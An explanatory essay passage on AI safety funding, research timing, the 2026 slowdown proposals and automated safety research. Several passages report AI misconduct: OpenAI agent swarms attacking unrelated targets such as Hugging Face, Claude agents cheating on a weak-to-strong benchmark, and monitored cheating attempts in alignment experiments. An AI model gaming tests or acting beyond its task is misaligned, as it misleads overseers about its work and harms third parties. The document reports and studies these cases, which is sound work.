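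### How much the field could absorb

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, says it has too few people to give the money away. In May 2026, a member of its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of this money was held up because very few advisers could find and check projects. Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

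A shortage of founders makes this worse. Coefficient Giving had a list of dozens of organisations it wanted to exist, such as specialised auditors and a credible scorecard for AI companies, but nobody suitable had applied to start them. It had begun recruiting founders itself, which takes much more staff time per dollar than reading applications. To free that time, it closed one of its open calls for proposals.

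Readers disputed this account in the comments. One named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The post's author replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors to stay independent, its next project may not be useful enough to fund, or it may still be waiting in the queue. Another reader estimated only about 28 safety workers for every grantmaker, and wondered whether some grantmakers should do the research themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the relevant number is how many people could be working on safety if they had funding.

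Rejected applicants complained instead that organisations had told them there were too many good candidates and too little money, while funders were saying the opposite. Both can be true if the shortage is of experienced people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers, and Coefficient Giving says the same limit applies to its own junior hires. Training can expand, but that takes years. MATS, a programme for new safety researchers, began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant and five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

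Funders offer little evidence. The post was a job advertisement, so its writer had a reason to make the job sound important, and it gives no count of good projects that went unfunded. Coefficient Giving could publish the number of proposals it judged worth funding but turned down or delayed for lack of staff, along with the total amount requested. Those figures would give a rough lower bound on how much money the field could use this year.

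The field's past growth gives another rough guide. The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes ten years. Higher salaries could probably speed this up by attracting experienced engineers from other fields. Funders can also buy computing power for researchers who have ideas but lack chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. But a funder who spent ten times as much next year would probably fund much weaker projects.

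### One third, or ten times

Two rules of thumb don't rely on economics. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The final version, with 25 authors, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Hassabis called for about ten times more effort but gave no calculation for that figure.

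Bengio and colleagues describe spending a third on safety as "comparable" to spending on capabilities, though it could leave capability research with twice as much. They argue for a large increase because an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, many of the problems have had little work, and preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more than 3%, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues also define safety research broadly enough to include making models more robust in new situations and reducing bias, so a company could get part of the way to a third by relabelling work it already does.

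The two rules, a tenfold increase and a one-third share, agree when safety research is measured by staff but not by computing. Safety staff made up about 3.4% of employees at four leading companies, so a tenfold increase would bring their share to 34%, almost exactly a third. But safety gets about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, so a tenfold increase would bring its share to 60%, while reaching a third would take a little more than five times as much.

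Spending a third of the research budget on safety is a practical target because the amount grows with the budget. A fixed increase, such as "ten times more", could soon become a small part of a larger total, like the computing power OpenAI pledged in 2023. But the right share depends on what the money can do. A company with good safety ideas and too few chips might sensibly spend more than a third, while one with no good ideas would waste most of it.

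Ten times this year's private donations would be $18 billion, which is within the range of $3.4 billion to $34 billion a year that the simple version of Jones's formula gives for the United States. This only weakly supports a large increase, because the range is wide enough to fit many other multiples.

### Who would pay

Lower extinction risk is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits and nobody can be excluded for not paying. Suppose a project costs $100 million and cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. If that reduction is worth $10 to each person, it is worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone, so they should want someone to do the project. For a company with 5,000 employees, the benefit to its own staff is worth only $50,000. The company therefore has little financial reason to pay for the project unless the work also helps it sell something.

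*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. This is the usual argument for public research grants. The paper also suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a shared insurer, which could then fund safety research on behalf of all of them.

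Competition adds to the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a company might race: it values early profits more than later ones, it bears only part of a disaster that would hit everyone, and it wants to win the prize before a rival does. Making a company pay for the harm it could cause would address the second reason but not the third. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies might each cut safety work to keep their place until winning was barely worth it. Jones told Gilson that this is a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory decides to race because the others will anyway.

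The main counterargument is that customers want products that work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. A bank using the model has to pay when the model gives a customer false information, so it will pay more for a safer one, and the supplier can earn back some of what it spent on safety. Competition among the businesses that buy the model generally increases the supplier's investment in safety. But the analysis assumes that these businesses are all alike, and its main version has only one supplier, which leaves out the race between AI companies.

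Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new hires who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says the companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. This is plausible, and it would explain why companies employ safety researchers when no law requires it. But Amodei runs one of these companies, and his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real".

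Companies might even slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that could both suffer from a disaster if their AI gets ahead of what anyone can make safe. Both pause when they are level with each other and only slightly past that point, but both race when they are far past it. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it shows when firms might wait for safety research but not whether they would pay for it.

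There is little data on any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that economic theory and studies of other industries suggest developers will spend too little on safety, but that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fake intimate images as an example of why developers might underspend. The victims are usually not customers, so the market gives developers little reason to prevent the harm.

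The market probably rewards safety work to the extent that paying customers would notice its absence. A business will quickly drop an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers have a strong reason to prevent that. But the business can't tell whether the same agent would help to seize power in five years, and it couldn't seek compensation afterward if the agent did. Companies will therefore tend to pay for reliability and underfund research on rare or distant disasters, the research that matters most in Jones's model.

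Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. With such a tax, no company could save money by leaving this research to its rivals. But a tax in one country would push some data centres abroad, so it would work best if the main chip-buying countries adopted it together. Governments could collect the money much faster than safety researchers could learn to spend it well.

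## Whether safety research should grow as AGI approaches

People can agree on how much safety research the world needs and still disagree about when to do it. One funder might pay 100 researchers for ten years, while another might save the money and pay 1,000 researchers in the last year before AGI. Both would fund 1,000 years of work. Hassabis wanted the effort to grow as AGI comes closer, which puts him between the two.

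### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the cases for early and late work. One reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that the main danger lay elsewhere, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

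Other considerations favour an early start:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is training people for the wrong problem, finding out in the first year saves far more than finding out in the ninth.
- **Building skills.** A researcher who learns a method early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growing the field.** Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
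- **Research that must happen in sequence.** If five results take two years each and each depends on the last, the work takes ten years however many people join. Ord was least sure about this one, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, gives the subject academic standing or helps attract people.

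### How the advice looks twelve years on

Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The most prominent researchers in the survey said 2050. Those dates left 25 to 35 years. If Hassabis is right that AGI will come around 2030, there were only about 16 years left, and the decade Ord set aside for growth took up most of them.

His point about nearsightedness has held up fairly well. Amodei now wants companies to slow down, but he writes that doing so in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight. But some early research kept its value. A method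 published in 2017 for training AI systems from human feedback became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions.

It is harder to judge whether people invested enough in growth. A forum recently reposted the Global Priorities Project copy of Ord's essay and asked readers whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. One replied that the movement still lacks the talent and power it needs to address its problems, and that people and money had repeatedly been diverted from the activities that made it grow. This is only one reader's impression, but it fits the current shortage of experienced researchers and grantmakers, which takes years to fix.

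### A worked example

Suppose a field's yearly output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that *n* people produce √*n* units a year. Each extra person adds less than the one before, perhaps because the best projects already have staff. A team of 100 produces 10 units a year, or 100 in ten years. A team of 1,000 that works only in the final year produces about 32, less than a third as much for the same amount of labour.

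The late plan therefore wins only if late work is more than about three times as valuable as early work. The exact threshold is slightly above four, because the steady team's final-year work also counts as late work. If early work has a tenth of the value of late work, as Ord thought plausible, the late plan wins easily.

But neither plan is usually the best. If work in the final year is worth *k* times as much as work in any earlier year, the best plan employs *k*² times as many people in that year. The table also includes a team that grows from 29 people to 229 at 26% a year, the rate at which technical safety research grew between 2022 and 2025. Each of the four plans uses 1,000 years of labour, and the table gives their results in units of early work.

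| Value of final-year work | 100 people throughout | 1,000 people in the final year | Growth of 26% a year | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as earlier work | 100 | 32 | 95 | 100 (100 people throughout) |
| 3 times as much | 120 | 95 | 125 | 134 (56 people, then 500) |
| 10 times as much | 190 | 316 | 231 | 330 (9 people, then 917) |

Steady growth is never the best plan here, but it is never the worst either, which gives Hassabis's position some support. The last row makes the late plan look better than it is, because it assumes that a field of nine people could find 908 more skilled researchers within a year, even though someone would have to train them first.

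### When funders should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model for people who give money. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Savings earn a return, so waiting buys more work later. The funder tries to maximise

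$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given how much research and influence the funder has built up by then, and *d* is a discount rate, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts achieve little and the middle ones achieve a lot.

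The inputs are Cook's best guesses. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so returns diminish faster than in the square-root example. Under that assumption, 1,000 people in the final year would produce a fifth as much as 100 people over ten years. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in less than three years.

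The best share of the money to spend each year up to 2030 depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most about 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule improved the result by as little as 1.6% when AGI was distant and hard to make safe, and by as much as 39% when it was close.

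The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is distant, early spending barely changes the chance of success, so the funder does better to save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, which it has no time to do if AGI is close.

Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a moment when everyone learns that AGI is coming soon. They expected money to buy little extra research by then, since only a few people inside the leading company might have the information and tools to do it. On their numbers, ten times the money in that period buys about 12% more research. Even so, being able to spend a tenth of the money in a final six months improved the overall result by 36%. The alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand, because earlier research makes the last-minute work cheaper.

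#### How far to trust the model

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed spending rate fell to between 4% and 6% a year. The best schedule with two rates was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from a small number of simulations, but they are probably a better guide than the 35%, and they are still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

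Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it handles research funded by others poorly. If universities and companies would solve most of the problem anyway, the funder's schedule matters much less. They also assume that spending cannot delay AGI.

One reader who replied to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI. A lower rate would favour saving. The same reader questioned Cook and Corlouer's second model, in which a funder builds up people, skills and trust and then uses them up in a "crunch" of direct work. The crunch peaks after the single most likely year for AGI, and the reader asked whether this was absurd enough to discredit the model. The late peak is less strange than it seems because the forecast has a long tail of late dates, so AGI will probably arrive after its most likely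 year, and the funder's capacity keeps growing in the meantime. But a funder who followed this plan would be badly prepared if AGI came early.

Savings can also vanish. Cook counted $32.3 billion in the wider movement that the AI money came from, and Sam Bankman-Fried owned more than half of that sum. His company, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the model appeared.

The first column is now the relevant one for someone who expects AGI around 2030, and it probably understates the case for spending, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder had eight years left and about four remain. Philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars. If that came to $20 billion, spending 30% of it would mean $6 billion a year, more than three times what private donors will probably give in 2026.

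### Nobody knows the date

A surge in safety research during the last year before AGI requires knowing when AGI will arrive. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected the milestone in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes this century.

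The two dates are about twenty years apart partly because they refer to different things. OpenAI wants a system that can do AI research. The panel forecast AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judge, diplomat and head teacher. An AI system could do AI research for years before any system beat professionals in all those occupations. March 2028 is also a company's target, while the panel's dates are forecasts by people with no product to deliver.

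The panel's dates still look late. It answered in April and May, before the faster progress that companies reported over the summer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for its automated researcher, about 29 months away. If the same ratio applied, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's ratio comes from much shorter forecasts.

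Ord's own date is between the two. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median for "transformative AI" was 2038. He defines this as systems that could take over the world and that double the pace of science and technology. He chose this definition because the arrival of such systems is the deadline for making AI safe. He also said he could not rule out their arrival in nine months.

A wrong forecast of when AGI will arrive hurts a late surge much more than steady work. Suppose that in the worked example there is an even chance that AGI arrives after five years instead of ten. The steady team then produces either 50 or 100 units, an average of 75, while the surge produces either nothing or 32, an average of 16. Late work would have to be much more valuable than in the original example to make up for this.

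Ord recommends a portfolio in which some people prepare for AGI next year, when the world would be least ready, while others work on treaties, institutions and technical methods that may take more than a decade. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone bet on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts more weight on early dates. He puts the probability that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He still wants plans that also work if this happens later, since a plan with no fallback after 2027 could fail as badly as one that assumes ten more years.

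### Signals instead of dates

Funders could also decide in advance to raise the safety budget by a set amount if AI reaches a measurable milestone.

Companies already use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough commitments of this kind early and revise them often. Governments could use similar thresholds to decide when to increase grants for safety research, and companies could use them to decide when to give it more computing power.

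The trigger has to come early enough and be hard to dispute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, compare three measures that could be used as a trigger in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They want to predict when the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One measure is time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that point. Another is AI companies' revenue. The three researchers prefer coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They take the gain above normal speed, estimate how often it doubles, and extend the trend. If engineers now worked at twice their normal speed and the gain doubled every six months, they would work at three times normal speed after six months, five times after a year and nine times after 18 months.

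People can also agree beforehand on what a signal would mean, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if various hypothetical signals appeared.

Triggers work much better for computing power than for researchers. A company can move chips from capability research to safety research within days, so a trigger that gives three months' warning is still useful. Training a good safety researcher can take years. If funders wait for the trigger before they pay for training, the new researchers may not be ready until after AGI arrives. Companies can therefore agree on triggers for computing power, but funders need to pay for training now.

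### Slowing capability research

Safety research also grows relative to capability research if capability research slows down. When other AI research uses 16 units of computing for every one used by safety research, halving the computing for other research or doubling the computing for safety would each bring the ratio to 8 to one.

A slowdown adds time as well. If AGI comes two years later in the worked example, the 100 researchers produce 120 units instead of 100. The team would need 144 people to produce 120 units in the original ten years. The extra years may also be the most valuable, since researchers would spend them studying systems much closer to AGI. Extra time also lets researchers finish work that must be done in sequence, which they could not do just by adding staff.

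Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group in Washington, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower AI progress could delay new medicines and cheap robotic labour. They still want the United States to prepare for a slowdown now, through steps that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

Bostrom (2026) thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay. His plan also depends on developers stopping at the right moment, which is hard if the system is dangerous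 before anyone deploys it.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they asked for the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now. This probably helped the letter attract so many signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

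In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators at each company, then coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with governments such as China's.

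Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Governments were much less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Amodei went further on 30 November. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security work would be exempt. He wants a law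 requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and allowing an agency to extend the wait substantially.

### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) put these delays into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

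The waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to measure the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
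| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

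Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are very uncertain and come from one family of models. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei defends the six-week delay as a substantial concession. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous. The delay may also do some good apart from its effect on that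 date, if it makes the next model harder to steal or better behaved.

Outsiders cannot easily check even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares began trading, about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors could have had legal consequences, so Anthropic very probably did move the date. Customers noticed little, because Anthropic released new models in September and November.

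### Competition

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of OpenAI, which paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI then released Astra although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

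A national law would remove much of this pressure between American companies but not the pressure from China. Amodei seems to think the United States can slow down enough within its present lead, especially if it keeps advanced chips from China. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

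The two positions depend on how much time safety research needs, and nobody has a good estimate. An American law might provide enough time if the research needs a year, but only an international agreement could if it needs ten.

Under such an agreement, each side would need to verify what the other was doing. Ord thinks people dismiss this too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found they could saw bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He prefers a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it, to a pause that ends automatically. But he accepts that a moratorium could backfire if chips pile up in the meantime and many developers wait just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends.

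### Regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its own position. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks said the same of Amodei's November plan. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

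A rule can favour a company even if its leaders sincerely believe in it. Mandatory tests and audits cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. The waiting period, however, would hold back the leader most and give rivals time to catch up, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection, it would probably have asked for the opposite.

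Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. This is a good reason for an independent agency to decide how long any wait lasts and which research is exempt. Lifland expects people to contest the agency's decisions because the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still trust the agency more than companies judging their own products.

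## Using AI systems to do the safety research

Training a safety researcher takes years, but a company with a capable AI agent can start a thousand more copies as soon as it has the chips to run them. If agents can do useful safety research, the size of the safety effort depends less on hiring and more on how many agents and how much computing power companies assign to it.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which wanted to build an AI system about as good as a person at working out how to make AI do what its developers intend. The team would then run this automated alignment researcher on a vast amount of computing power. OpenAI later disbanded the team but kept the idea. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled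 researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher in 2028 and hopes it will also work on safety and alignment.

### How much research AI does now

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

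Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end. But OpenAI's research staff clearly value their agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

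OpenAI's best-known figure is its estimate that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13% in March. In its September report, OpenAI said it makes such estimates with an AI classifier that reviews sessions in which researchers gave work to agents, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. If the October figure also excludes them, and 30 of every 100 tasks had unclear outcomes but were really failures, the true success rate would be 32%. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the rise since March.

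Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Leading is level 4, and Claude had not reached level 5 in any kind of work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and, according to Business Today, acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work.

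The two percentages are not comparable. An agent could lead a task and fail at it, which would raise Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic doesn't report how much of its safety research Claude led, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its agents succeeded at safety research. Those figures would be more useful than the ones the companies do give. OpenAI reports only that documented human workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than in any other major research area. Anthropic reports only that safety research used 6% of the computing power for all AI research in the July sample week, and 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part.

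### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The clearest experiment in automated safety research returned to a problem that the Superalignment team had studied. People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model teach a strong one, and then check whether the student does better than its teacher. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

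$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, was a co-author. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000.

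The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents could also submit results as often as they liked and see the score each time, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting the test. Their best method did well on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well on programming (0.47, still double the human result). Their second-best method made programming performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

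The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but had not predicted these tricks.

### Ten alignment failures

A later experiment was closer to real use. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour one at a time, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. It repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested the result. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so raising a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and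 on models up to 4.7 times as large.

On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its runs, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal they could not test and revise. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic treats the result as a reason to have Claude find promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a fair contest.

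Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much stronger evidence than the failed transfer in the spring, because Anthropic was preparing this model for customers.

The results apply only to failures that somebody already knows how to test, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Claude mostly refined published ideas, and 98% of the methods it proposed against flattery used the same known technique. Another Claude model, used as a monitor, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%).

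### The case for cheap safety research

Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has more good research directions than people to pursue them, and that agents are far easier and cheaper to add than people. Their agents cost about $22 an hour, or $44,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, one agent for each of the 1,100 people in the AI safety field in 2025 would cost about $48 million a year, less than 3% of what private donors will probably give this year.

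These agents' experiments were unusually quick, though. Each training run on their small models took less than two hours, so they could try an idea and improve it the same day. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That can't happen if each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the one before it.

The argument also assumes three things that have little to do with price: that someone can check the work, that the systems will do it as well as they can, and that companies will assign them to safety research.

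### Work that people can check

The agents' ideas were easy to check in the weak-to-strong experiment because each one produced a numerical result. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect checking to get harder if agents are rewarded only for results, because the agents may find methods that work but nobody understands.

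Agents do much worse when there is no score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026), a team from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute gave frontier agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and both agents stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed mostly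 because of poor judgement, which running more copies of the same agent would not obviously fix.

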